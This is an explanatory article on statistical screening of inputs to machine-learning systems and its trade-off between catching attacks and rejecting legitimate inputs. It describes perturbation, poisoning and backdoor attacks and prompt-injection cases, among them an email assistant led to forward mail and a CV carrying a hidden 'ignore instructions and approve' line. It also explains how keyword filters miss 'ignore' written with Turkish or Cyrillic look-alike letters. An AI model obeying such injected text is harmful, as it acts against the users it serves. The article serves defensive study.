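# Statistical screening of inputs to machine-learning systems: detecting adversarial patterns without rejecting legitimate variation

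## How models are attacked through their data, and what a screen measures

A statistical input screen scores each input to a machine-learning system, either by how far it departs from what the system normally receives or by how closely it resembles known attacks, and then rejects the input, alters it or lets it pass. Operators use such screens because an attacker can make a model fail through its data, without breaking into the computer it runs on. Legitimate inputs also vary a great deal, so a screen strict enough to stop most attacks will usually reject some legitimate photographs, emails or questions too. A fair evaluation of any screen therefore has to count both the attacks it stops and the legitimate inputs it rejects.

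### How a model learns, and where a screen can sit

A machine-learning model gets its rules from examples, rather than from a programmer who writes them down. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write such a model as $\hat{y} = f(\theta, x)$, where $x$ is the input (say, the pixel values of a photograph), $\hat{y}$ is the label the model gives it, and $\theta$ is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm sets the parameters by repeatedly running the model on examples that already carry the right answer, measuring the error, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. Developers keep back part of the data as a test set, to see how the model does on examples it did not train on. They then put the model into use on new inputs.

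All this assumes that the training examples and the later inputs come from the same probability distribution, meaning they contain the same kinds of thing in about the same proportions. An attacker deliberately breaks that assumption, but a screen also relies on it. If legitimate inputs tomorrow should look broadly like legitimate inputs today, then the screen can compare new inputs with a sample of today's legitimate ones, called the reference data.

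*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage, and attackers can target either. A screen can therefore go in front of the training set, where there is time to compare a whole batch of examples with one another, or in front of the running model, where it often has to judge a single input quickly.

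Developers cannot always screen the data a model is trained on. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, describes developers who gather data from outside sources but run the training themselves, and these can screen what they gather. Other developers send their data to a contractor and get back a finished model. Screening would do little for them, since the data they sent was clean and any tampering happened afterwards, out of their sight. Developers who download a ready-made model and train only its last part on their own data can screen their own examples, but not the ones used to train the part they downloaded.

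### Four ways to attack through data

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers defeated a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute, for each pixel of an image, which direction of change would increase the model's error. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's parameters, but the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image. One standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the error, and pulls it back whenever it gets too far from the original.

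*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public league table of image classifiers under attack, sets two conditions for a successful perturbation $\delta$ of an input $x$ with true label $y$. The model's output for $x + \delta$ must differ from $y$, and $\delta$ must belong to a set of allowed changes, which researchers typically choose so that the true label stays the same. Without the second condition, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and claim success when the model output "dog".

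In practice the allowed set is a distance and a bound on it, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon). Serban and colleagues list three distances in common use:

- $L_0$ counts how many pixels change, however much each one changes.
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the square root.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

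The most familiar setting is an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this bound lets the attacker change each number by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the full range. Croce and colleagues use it for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and use 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

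For CIFAR-10 they also use an $L_2$ bound of 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each), so this bound allows an attacker to move every value by a little over 2 steps out of 255, or a single value by 127. The choice of distance therefore affects what sort of change the attacker makes and what sort of trace a screen might find. The road-sign stickers would exceed any tight $L_\infty$ limit because they turn light patches dark, yet they leave most of the sign unchanged. Real attackers don't have to stay within either limit, and Croce and colleagues call resistance to small bounded changes necessary but not sufficient.

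Developers can also harden the model itself, mostly by training it on perturbed examples, but hardened models still make many errors under attack, which explains some of the interest in screens. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 hardened models from the RobustBench catalogue. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 labels 75.28% of images correctly under attack. Hardening also reduces accuracy for legitimate users, since this model labels 93.6% of untouched images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

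*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the benchmark's standard attack, at the 8/255 setting, changes images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. A screen's success at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a subtler attack.

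*Poisoning* means placing harmful examples in a model's training data. An early case, which Vassilev and colleagues date to 2008, involved spam filters. The attacker sends spam containing long runs of words found in legitimate mail. The filter trains on these messages as examples of spam and learns to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam. The attacker's purpose is to make the filter reject so much legitimate mail that it is no longer worth using.

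Cinà and colleagues call this sort of poisoning indiscriminate, because it raises the error on inputs in general. Targeted poisoning aims to cause errors on only a few chosen inputs. A developer who watches a model's overall accuracy will usually notice the collapse caused by indiscriminate poisoning but may miss targeted poisoning, because a handful of wrong answers among many thousands hardly changes the average. Poisoning also happens outside the laboratory. Cinà and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to learn language from its users, which learned offensive statements from them.

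A *backdoor* is behaviour planted through poisoning that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose the trigger is a small white square. The attacker pastes it into the corner of some training images and labels them all "speed limit", whatever they show. Because the square very reliably predicts the label, the model learns to associate the two. Once the model is in use, the attacker can add the square to any image and get "speed limit" back. The model still classifies images without the square as usual, so a test on clean data doesn't reveal the backdoor.

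Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attacker has to control data at two stages, supplying poisoned examples during training and the trigger when the model is in use. The defender therefore has two chances to detect the attack, but both are difficult because the attacker can choose a trigger that looks innocent. Researchers have poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers, which many people wear anyway.

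*Prompt injection* is text placed in a language model's input to redirect the model. Language models receive their operator's instructions and the documents they are working on as text through the same channel, and have no reliable way to keep the two apart. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a model built into an email program. An attacker sends the user a message containing an instruction to forward certain emails to an address the attacker controls, and the model may follow that instruction when it reads the message. In this example a third party attacks the user, but a user can also type the redirecting text directly, for instance to get around the operator's restrictions.

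Prompt injection has no equivalent of $\epsilon$, because the attacker can write anything and does not have to stay close to an original message. The hostile sentence can also be ordinary English. Colleagues normally write things like "Please forward this to accounts", so screening text is a rather different task from looking for faint noise in photographs.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

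Screens compute scores in two main ways. An *anomaly score* measures how much an input differs from the reference data. A very simple one is the number of standard deviations between a measurable property of the input, such as message length, and the average for the reference data. Computing it requires no examples of attacks, which *Input threats*, a guide from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, treats as the defining feature of this kind of check. A *trained detector* is a small machine-learning classifier that has learnt from labelled examples of attacks and legitimate inputs. Its score measures how much an input resembles the attacks in its training data.

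Either way, the result is a score, and the screen flags every input that scores above a threshold somebody has picked. Two rates describe how well the screen performs. The *detection rate*, which papers often call the true-positive rate, is the share of hostile inputs that the screen flags. The *false-rejection rate*, which papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags.

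In an invented example, a screen scores 1,000 legitimate inputs and 100 hostile ones on a scale from 0 to 100, and its operator tries two thresholds.

| Threshold | Legitimate inputs flagged (of 1,000) | False-rejection rate | Hostile inputs flagged (of 100) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 10% | 95 | 95% |
| 80 | 10 | 1% | 70 | 70% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 catches 25 more attacks but also flags 90 more legitimate inputs. Each input has the same score in both rows; only the threshold differs. As long as some legitimate inputs score higher than some hostile ones, no threshold can eliminate both kinds of error. To improve one error rate without worsening the other, the operator needs a score that separates the two groups better.

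A single accuracy figure would hide this. At the threshold of 60, the screen judges 995 of the 1,100 inputs correctly, an accuracy of 90.5%. A screen that never flags anything has a higher accuracy, 90.9%, because it judges all 1,000 legitimate inputs correctly, even though it misses all 100 attacks.

Researchers often plot the detection rate against the false-rejection rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve summarizes the screen's performance in one number, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. This number also reflects performance at thresholds that no operator would choose, such as one that rejects half of all honest users. A screen can therefore have a fairly high area and still catch few attacks at the low false-rejection rates most services would need.

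Papers often report a screen's detection rate at a fixed false-rejection rate, such as 1%, so that screens can be compared on equal terms. If one paper reports 95% detection and another 70%, the figures are not comparable unless both papers used the same false-rejection rate, because a single screen could produce both figures at different false-rejection rates.

It also suits how operators set a threshold. OWASP advises testing the detection on normal use and setting the threshold where the false-rejection rate is still acceptable. With 1,000 legitimate inputs and a 1% limit, the operator sorts the scores and places the cut-off just below the tenth highest. This step requires no attack examples, which helps because operators usually have plenty of ordinary traffic but few examples of the next attack.

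In the example, the 1% rate is based on only ten inputs above the threshold. Another sample of 1,000 could easily contain six or fifteen, and a claim about a 0.1% rate would be based on a single input. The detection rate holds only for the attacks that the researchers tried, and an attacker who knows the screen will try others. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the service's traffic, how rare attacks are, and how much harm a wrongful rejection does.

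### What happens to a flagged input

A screen can do three things with an input it has flagged. It can *reject* the input, so that the model never answers it or, if it is a training example, never learns from it. It can *alter* the input and then pass it to the model. OWASP mentions trimming a prompt, removing sensitive content and normalising the input; for training data, the equivalent might be correcting a label that looks wrong. Or it can *set the input aside* for a person to review.

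An operator could use both thresholds in the table by rejecting everything above 80 and sending whatever falls between 60 and 80 to a reviewer. The screen would reject 10 legitimate inputs and 70 hostile ones outright, and the reviewer would receive 90 legitimate inputs and 25 hostile ones. If the reviewer judged every one correctly, the service would reach 95% detection at a 1% false-rejection rate, which neither threshold achieves alone. However, the reviewer would have to inspect 115 of every 1,100 inputs, 90 honest users would face a delay, and any mistakes by the reviewer would worsen those rates.

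Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (websites that imitate a trusted one to steal passwords) that works in a similar way and sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images instead of using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

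## How statistical screening differs from conventional validation

*Conventional validation* tests an input against a written rule about its type, format, range or permitted values. For example, a web form may accept a date of birth only if the date exists and is in the past. Programmers used such checks long before anyone built statistical screens, and systems with a screen normally still run them.

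Van der Loo and de Jonge (2020), in *Data Validation*, define this formally. A validation function takes any data set that somebody might have observed and returns True or False:

$$v: \text{possible data sets} \to \{\text{True}, \text{False}\}$$

Under one definition, a validation rule must allow at least one possible data set to pass and at least one to fail, since a rule that everything passes checks nothing. Examples include the rules that an age must be a whole number and that an employed person must be 15 or older. Anyone who applies the second rule to a record reading "employed, 14" will get the same answer, that the record fails.

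A statistical screen computes a number first. Write $s(x; R)$ for the score of an input $x$ measured against the reference data $R$. The screen flags the input when

$$s(x; R) > t$$

where $t$ is the threshold. The score is a degree of departure, so a screen always needs a threshold and always has two error rates.

Once the operator has fixed $t$, a screen also returns yes or no, so it technically meets van der Loo and de Jonge's definition, and anyone with the same reference data can repeat the calculation. It differs from conventional validation in where its boundary comes from. Foorthuis (2026), in *Data Quality Assessments*, separates norm-driven checks, which people design from requirements set in advance, from data-driven checks, which start from the data themselves. The 15 in the employment rule was set by someone deciding who can count as employed, whereas a screen's boundary is calculated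 from a sample and would have been different with another sample.

### What each check needs, and how it goes wrong

Whoever writes a validation rule has to know in advance what an acceptable input looks like. MITRE's *CWE-20*, an entry on faulty input checks in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends listing what is acceptable and rejecting everything else. In its example, a field for colours should not accept "boat", even though the word contains only permitted characters. A developer can list acceptable colours but cannot describe every acceptable photograph of a road sign. The operator of a statistical screen therefore supplies examples instead of a rule, and has to trust that they cover the legitimate inputs and contain no attacks.

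Validation checks whether an input meets a rule, while statistical screening gives a low anomaly score to an input that resembles past ones. Neither measures intent, so an attacker can craft an input that passes both.

Validation rules also reject legitimate inputs. Van der Loo and de Jonge give the example of one rule that requires men to have an income above 2,000 and another that requires them to have an income below 1,000. Records of women can satisfy both rules, but every record of a man fails at least one. A developer can find this mistake by reading the rules or using software that searches for contradictions, and can then correct it permanently. A statistical screen can reject legitimate inputs without any such mistake. If ten of 1,000 legitimate inputs score above its threshold, the screen flags all ten, and the operator learns that they are legitimate only by investigating them.

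The two checks also become outdated in different ways. A list of permitted country codes goes out of date when a new country appears, and the developer can tell from the first complaint by one of its citizens which entry is missing. A statistical screen can get worse without a missing entry to reveal the problem. Suppose the scores of legitimate inputs are normally distributed and the operator sets the threshold so that 1% exceed it. If users' habits change and the average score rises by half a standard deviation, about 3.4% of legitimate inputs will exceed the same threshold. The operator can update the reference data with recent traffic, but that traffic may include an attacker's inputs.

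A person whose input fails a rule can usually learn why. In *The openESEA Modelling Language for Ethical, Social and Environmental Accounting* (2022), every validation rule for survey answers comes with a message to the user. Some rules detect errors, which the user has to correct, and others raise warnings about answers that may be right but are worth rechecking. The operator of a statistical screen can say only that an input was unlike earlier ones or resembled known attacks. That can still help if the score depends on a single measurement, such as length, but a score that combines hundreds of measurements gives the user little idea what to correct.

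Explaining a score also creates a security risk. Publishing the score and its threshold lets an attacker adjust an input until its score falls just below the threshold, whereas knowing the required date format doesn't help anyone get a malformed date accepted. For generative models, OWASP recommends telling users when a system blocks their input, unless the input is clearly malicious, but the operator of a statistical screen often can't be sure which flagged inputs are malicious.

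### Four inputs that test the distinction

Conventional validation can confirm that a CIFAR-10 image file opens, that the image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and that every value is a whole number from 0 to 255. An image with an adversarial perturbation that changes each value by at most 8 passes these checks, because the attacker keeps every value within that range. Tighter limits on single values wouldn't help, because legitimate photographs contain all of those values as well. The attack is in the pattern across thousands of values, which a statistical screen can try to measure. OWASP draws the same contrast, describing such inputs as valid in form and meaning but crafted to exploit what the model has learnt.

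A medical reading can be valid and extreme. Suppose a clinic accepts any resting heart rate that is a whole number from 20 to 300 beats a minute. A patient's reading of 38 passes. But if the clinic's reference data have an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 12, the reading is (75 − 38) / 12 = 3.1 standard deviations below average, and a screen with a threshold of 3 flags it. The score is the same whether the patient is a very fit cyclist, the patient is seriously ill, or the sensor is loose. Foorthuis notes that unusual records may be correct, so a person has to make the final judgement. Automatic rejection would be worst for a patient who is ill, because the clinic needs to know about the abnormal heart rate.

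A range check whose limits came from past data is harder to classify. A payment company might sort last year's 100,000 legitimate payments by amount, set aside the lowest 500 and the highest 500, and find that the rest lie between £2 and £4,800. A developer then writes the rule "accept amounts from £2 to £4,800". The rule looks like validation and produces a clear error message, but it is a statistical screen. The company has chosen a false-rejection rate of 1%, probably without calling it that, and the rate will change as prices rise.

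Van der Loo and de Jonge discuss a similar limit, the expectation that a certain economic sector will not grow by more than 5% in a quarter. They treat it the same way as strict logical rules, because somebody has to decide whether the data are usable. That is reasonable for describing the decision, but the payment company needs to distinguish the two kinds of limit. If £4,800 were a legal maximum, a payment of £4,900 would be forbidden however many honest customers wanted to make one, whereas a percentile shows only that such payments were rare last year. The company should therefore count how many honest payments the limit stops, and revise the limit when customers' habits change.

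Well-formed text can contain an instruction to a language model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruitment system that uses a language model to score CVs. In a hidden line of the CV, one candidate tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The file can still be valid, with a normal length and correct spelling.

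A developer could add a rule that rejects the phrase "ignore previous instructions". David C advises being wary of lists of banned phrases, because an attacker can reword the request in endless ways. The rule would also reject an honest security researcher who quoted the phrase in her CV to describe her work. A screen that scores the whole text might handle both cases better, but it would still have to decide whether a sentence such as "This candidate should go straight to interview" was an attack, since a genuine referee might write it.

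### Why databases have a remedy that language models lack

SQL injection, an older attack on websites, also hides an instruction inside text. SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases. A careless program builds its command by pasting the user's text between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

An attacker types an apostrophe instead of the name, which closes the quotation early, and then adds a command that the database will run.

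Validation can stop an attacker from writing commands into an input when the set of permitted inputs is narrow. MITRE notes that restricting a customer number to the digits 0 to 9 leaves an attacker without the characters needed to do this. This doesn't work for surnames, because names such as O'Reilly contain an apostrophe, which is also a dangerous character. A program that rejects apostrophes will turn away Ms O'Reilly, while deleting them will make it record her name incorrectly.

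Programmers solved the problem by separating the command from the data. In a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database then treats the surname as data, whatever characters it contains. Nobody has to judge whether the surname looks hostile, so the defence needs no threshold and Ms O'Reilly's name is accepted with its apostrophe. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

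Language models have no such gap. The recruiter's request and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to prioritise the recruiter's request. David C expects such measures to make attacks harder, but argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. OWASP also finds no equivalent of the parameterised query.

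The defender must therefore try to recognise hostile text by its content, and will sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes miss attacks. OWASP describes the risk of both errors as substantial. David C would put more effort into limiting what the system can do after an attack succeeds. He endorses a proposal that a model reading material from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. A model that reads emails from strangers would then have access only to tools that a stranger could use. This is again a written rule, but it governs the system's actions, so it still holds when a screen misses the hostile email.

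### Anomaly scores and trained detectors

An anomaly score measures how unusual an input is, while a trained detector's score measures how much it resembles an attack. If a service normally receives English, a harmless letter in Welsh may get a high anomaly score but a low detector score. An injection in fluent business English might get a high detector score, though its anomaly score could be ordinary. Both screens can also wrong legitimate users, since the first may flag the Welsh letter and the second might flag a security trainer's honest email that quotes a known attack.

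An anomaly score works like a loose list of acceptable inputs, and a trained detector like a loose list of forbidden ones. MITRE warns that a check that looks only for bad inputs will probably miss at least one, especially when its environment changes. A trained detector can recognise rewordings that a literal list of phrases would miss, but it has still learnt from past attacks. An anomaly score might flag an entirely new kind of attack, but for the same reason it will also flag entirely new kinds of legitimate input.

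Foorthuis groups supervised anomaly detection, which looks for known patterns, with specification-based validation, and treats only unsupervised detection as exploratory. This is sensible because labelled attacks specify in advance what to look for. But a trained detector still has a threshold and two error rates, and someone whose input it rejects can't look up the rule they broke, so it belongs with statistical screening when the concern is its effect on users.

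An anomaly score computed only from legitimate data can still depend on knowledge of particular attacks. OWASP lists statistical methods for recognising adversarial inputs because these inputs often deviate from normal ones on some measure. A researcher may choose the measure by studying a set of attacks and finding one on which they stand out. The resulting screen may do much worse on other attacks.

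### What OWASP means by "input validation"

The entry on anomalous input handling in OWASP's *AI Exchange* defines the control as detecting, and potentially responding to, input that is "odd", meaning significantly different from the training data or even invalid. It notes that this is also called "input validation". The entry therefore covers both a date in the wrong format and a photograph unlike the ones the model trained on.

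MITRE uses "input validation" more narrowly than OWASP, to mean checking whether an input meets expectations without changing it, and acknowledges that others use the term far more loosely. Elsewhere in its guide, OWASP contrasts "traditional input validation" with screening for adversarial inputs. A supplier who promises that a product "validates all inputs" might therefore mean that it checks them against a list of permitted formats, screens them statistically, or does both. The buyer can find out by asking for the false-rejection rate and the data behind it.

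OWASP illustrates the control with a self-driving car whose system was trained on vehicles, pedestrians and common animals such as cats and dogs. If a horse appears on the road, the screen should recognise that the image falls outside the training data, but the horse is not an attack, and the car can't handle it by discarding the image. In another example, the system should recognise a newly released car as new but still a car. OWASP suggests that a system can log such a harmless novelty, or let the model process it if the model can be expected to handle it correctly. For odd input in general, OWASP lists responses ranging from ignoring it to raising an alert or stopping the model's processing.

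According to the OWASP guide, statistical screening can flag harmless inputs that are unusual and miss malicious inputs that look ordinary. Attackers have also crafted inputs specifically to evade this kind of detection. OWASP describes it as often ineffective against adversarial perturbations, because attackers design them to look like normal input, though visible patches may still stand out.

These limits are hard to reconcile with the guide's opening argument for the control, which is that odd input is suspicious in every attack because attackers behave differently from normal users. Their behaviour may well differ over a long series of queries even though each input looks normal. OWASP judges the control's usefulness by weighing its detection rate against the effort of building it, any slowing of the system and the number of false alarms.

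Altering an input is a separate decision from rejecting it. OWASP describes adding noise to an input, or smoothing or compressing an image, so that a carefully prepared perturbation stops working. If the system does this to every input, honest users may get worse answers. The guide suggests instead running the model on both the original and the altered version, and using the answer from the altered one only when the two answers differ strongly. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues ask developers to test both how many attacks these changes stop and how much information they destroy. They also warn that the changes can make the model's answer harder to explain.

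### Why validation runs before the screen

Simple checks come first partly because they need less information. Van der Loo and de Jonge describe a common order that begins with range checks, each of which needs only one value, and moves on to rules that combine several variables, people or dates. A statistical screen fits after these because it usually needs a body of reference data and can't compute a heart-rate score for an entry that reads "not taken".

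Validation also protects the reference data. Suppose the clinic's average of 75 and standard deviation of 12 came from 1,000 readings, and ten more records use 999 to mark a missing value. If nobody removes them, the average rises to 84 and the standard deviation to 92. A reading of 250, which scores 14.6 against the clean data, now scores only 1.8 and passes the screen. The rule limiting readings to between 20 and 300 would have removed all ten placeholders.

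A system that uses a statistical screen still needs conventional validation. Foorthuis gives the example of a rule that a person under 18 may not hold a driving licence. In a record that breaks this rule, the age and the licence may each be common, so a screen that scores every field separately would miss it. A validation check that applies the rule catches every such record and needs no threshold.

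Text needs preparation before either check. MITRE advises developers to decode an input and convert it to a standard form before validating it, because an attacker can otherwise hide forbidden content in an unusual encoding. OWASP gives the example of a filter that converts text to lower case before looking for the word "ignore". On a computer configured for Turkish, the capital I in "IGNORE" becomes a dotless ı, and the filter misses the word. It can also miss words containing Cyrillic letters that look identical to Latin ones, because the usual standardisation leaves those letters unchanged. OWASP recommends converting look-alikes to a common form before matching, and treating a mixture of alphabets within one word as a possible sign of an anomaly. The filter can then apply its written rule to the converted word, and the statistical screen can use the mixture as evidence.

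A developer also has to decide where in the system to run these checks. OWASP recommends checking data as early as possible, for instance when it arrives from an outside source, so that the developer can see which source it came from. MITRE recommends validating data after the program has combined it from several sources, because pieces that pass separately may break a restriction when combined. Checking at both points makes sense for prompt injection, since an attacker can split a hostile request into parts that each look harmless.

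## Legitimate variation, and why unusual does not mean hostile

*Legitimate variation* covers all the differences among honest inputs. Honest inputs differ in many ways, so the fact that an input is unusual is not good evidence of an attack.

A system that reads road signs receives photographs of the same kind of stop sign that differ in angle, light and wear. Reference data of any size will contain plenty of this variation within a class. A stop sign half covered in snow is rare, and the reference data may hold one example or none. Sensor noise from the camera makes pictures taken at night grainy. A grainy picture differs from a clean one at almost every pixel, much as an adversarially perturbed picture does, although nobody chose the noise.

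Some legitimate inputs are rare because few people send them. If the operator collected most of the reference data in England, bilingual signs in Wales will look unusual. Unlike snow, which affects every driver occasionally, this problem affects the same drivers every day. If 1% of the reference data come from Wales, a screen can meet a target of 1% false rejections while flagging every Welsh sign.

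The reference data contains no examples of new kinds of input, such as a sign for a type of vehicle that did not exist last year, and collecting more of last year's photographs would not supply any. Legitimate inputs also change over time, which researchers call drift. Paint fades, councils replace old signs, and the operator buys better cameras.

An input can therefore be usual or unusual, and separately it can be honest or hostile:

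| | Honest | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | A clear photograph of a stop sign in daylight | A clear photograph of a stop sign that an attacker chose because the model misreads it |
| Unusual | A stop sign half covered in snow | A stop sign with black and white stickers on it |

An anomaly score separates unusual inputs from typical ones, but the operator wants to separate hostile inputs from legitimate ones. Lowering the threshold will do little to catch an attacker who sends clear photographs, because they look like typical inputs.

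### Ordinary photographs that models misread

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 such photographs without altering them. They downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of object and animal from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users label their own photographs. They ran the pictures through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and discarded every picture that either version labelled correctly or came close to doing so. Graduate students then picked out clear images that showed only one of the 200 kinds.

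DenseNet-121, a classifier that was not used to select these photographs, labelled about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers are usually at least 90% accurate on standard test images of the same 200 classes. The researchers estimated that their students labelled roughly 90% of the difficult set correctly.

Many of the mistakes seem to come from backgrounds and textures. Classifiers had learnt to associate snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In pictures of a swimming alligator, the model's predictions changed between frames and included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

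Hendrycks and colleagues kept only pictures that a model had already misclassified, so the 2% does not measure how often models fail on everyday photographs. The classifiers also date from 2019 or earlier, and newer ones may classify many of these pictures correctly. But an attacker with a copy of a newer model could use it to filter pictures in the same way and collect the ones it misclassifies.

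As a collection, these photographs are unusual. A standard measure of distance between two sets of images gave about 1 for two ordinary samples from ImageNet and about 50 for the difficult photographs against an ordinary sample. But that measure compares whole collections, and a screen in front of a running model has to judge one photograph at a time.

The same team built a second set of 2,000 images of things outside the classifier's 1,000 categories, keeping only images that ResNet-50 labeled with high confidence. A common anomaly score treats low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input. On this set, DenseNet-121's confidence separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones hardly better than chance. So a screen can flag a legitimate input that anyone would recognize, and can also pass an object of a kind the model was never trained on.

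### The argument that attacks must look different

Some researchers have argued that hostile inputs cannot avoid being statistically different. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, claim that this follows from what an adversarial example is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each class of input has a real distribution. A model trains on a limited number of examples, so it learns only an approximation of that distribution.
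2. All the adversarial examples of a class together form a distribution of their own. It is consistent with the real one, since a perturbed picture of a cat still shows a cat.
3. The adversarial distribution must differ from the learned one, because otherwise the model would classify the adversarial examples correctly.
4. Some statistical tests will detect any difference between two distributions, given enough samples from each. Such a test can therefore tell adversarial examples from the training data.

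The third step is the weak point because it equates the distribution the model has learnt with that of the training data. The test in the fourth step compares new inputs with the training data, not with what the model has learnt. Models also misclassify some natural inputs, so a wrong answer does not prove that the input came from a different distribution.

The argument that adversarial examples and legitimate inputs have different distributions can be repaired. Suppose a model errs on 2% of legitimate inputs. It errs on every adversarial example by definition, so the two collections cannot have the same distribution, and Grosse and colleagues are right that a difference exists. But the argument shows only that one collection contains more of the model's mistakes. To use that difference directly, a screen would need the correct label for every input, and an operator who had those labels would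 not need the model. The legitimate inputs that the model gets wrong, taken as a group, also differ from legitimate inputs in general in this way.

The definition doesn't establish whether attacks leave some other trace that a screen can measure, so researchers have to test for one. Grosse and colleagues found measurable differences in samples of about 50 inputs from the attacks they tried, but this is evidence only about those attacks.

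They also acknowledge that their test cannot judge single inputs. An invented example shows how much easier it can be to judge a batch. Suppose that the scores of legitimate inputs are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that hostile inputs have the same spread but an average of 0.2. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the legitimate inputs and only 1.7% of the hostile ones, which makes it nearly useless. Now suppose the operator averages the scores of 1,000 inputs at a time. Random differences mostly cancel out, so the average of a legitimate batch has a standard deviation of only 0.03. A batch of only hostile inputs will average about 0.2, more than six standard deviations above the legitimate average. A test that flags 1% of legitimate batches will therefore catch practically all such batches.

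If ten of the 1,000 inputs are hostile, they raise the average by 0.002. The same test then flags about 1.2% of the batches that contain an attack, hardly more than the 1% of attack-free batches it flags by mistake. When it correctly flags a batch, the operator learns that somebody is attacking the system but not which inputs to reject.

### A limit set by the model's own mistakes

An attacker who submits only natural errors puts a ceiling on what any screen can achieve. Let $e$ be the share of legitimate inputs on which the model errs, and $r$ the screen's false-rejection rate. Write $E$ for the event that the model errs on a legitimate input and $F$ for the event that the screen flags it. The flagged inputs include those that are both flagged and misread, so

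$$r = P(F) \ge P(F \text{ and } E) = P(F \mid E) \times e$$

and dividing by $e$ gives

$$P(F \mid E) \le \frac{r}{e}$$

If the attacker picks at random from the model's natural errors, the detection rate is $P(F \mid E)$, the probability that the screen flags an input given that the model gets it wrong. This rate can't exceed the false-rejection rate divided by $e$, the model's natural error rate.

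Out of 10,000 legitimate inputs, a model with $e$ = 2% misreads 200, and a screen with a false-rejection rate of 0.5% flags 50. Even if the model misreads all 50, the screen has flagged only a quarter of the misread inputs, so it catches at most 25% of the attacks. If its flags were unrelated to the model's mistakes, it would catch 0.5%. To catch every attack, the screen would have to flag all 200 misread inputs, which would mean rejecting 2% of legitimate inputs, or more if it also flagged any that the model reads correctly.

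No statistic can exceed this limit at a given false-rejection rate, however much reference data the operator has. A more accurate model can raise the limit. Halving $e$ to 1% would lift it from 25% to 50% and leave the attacker with fewer errors to choose from.

The dragonfly photographs in the study by Hendrycks and colleagues suggest how large $e$ can be on unfamiliar material. Of 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist, 8,925 (11%) passed the filter. With $e$ at 11% and false rejections at 0.5%, the ceiling would be about 4.6%. This is only a guide, because users may have mislabelled some pictures and the filter required a clearer failure than an ordinary wrong answer.

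The calculation assumes that any mistake will do for the attacker, but a burglar who wants a camera to recognise him as one particular employee may find no natural photograph that achieves this. It also assumes that the attacker's choices have the same mix as the model's natural errors. The detection rate would be higher for an attacker who favoured the strangest errors and lower for one who avoided them. Finally, the calculation covers only screens that judge each input alone. An operator might still notice an account that submits the same photograph forty times.

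A false rejection under this attack may be better than a wrong answer if the model would have misread the honest driver's photograph. An operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers could therefore accept a false-rejection rate near $e$, whether or not anyone is attacking.

### Why low probability is a poor sign of attack

Researchers have often proposed low probability as an anomaly score. The operator fits a *generative model*, which learns to produce new examples like its training data and can also estimate the probability of a given input. The screen then flags inputs to which the model assigns low probability. This works reasonably well when each input is a single number, such as a heart rate in the earlier clinic example.

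Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, whose pictures show things like dogs, ships and lorries, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured probability in bits per dimension, roughly the length of the code needed to store each pixel value, so a lower figure means a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, which means the model assigned far higher probability to the house numbers than to the kind of picture it had trained on. Two other types of generative model gave the same result. A screen that flagged improbable images would have rejected legitimate CIFAR-10 pictures before the house numbers.

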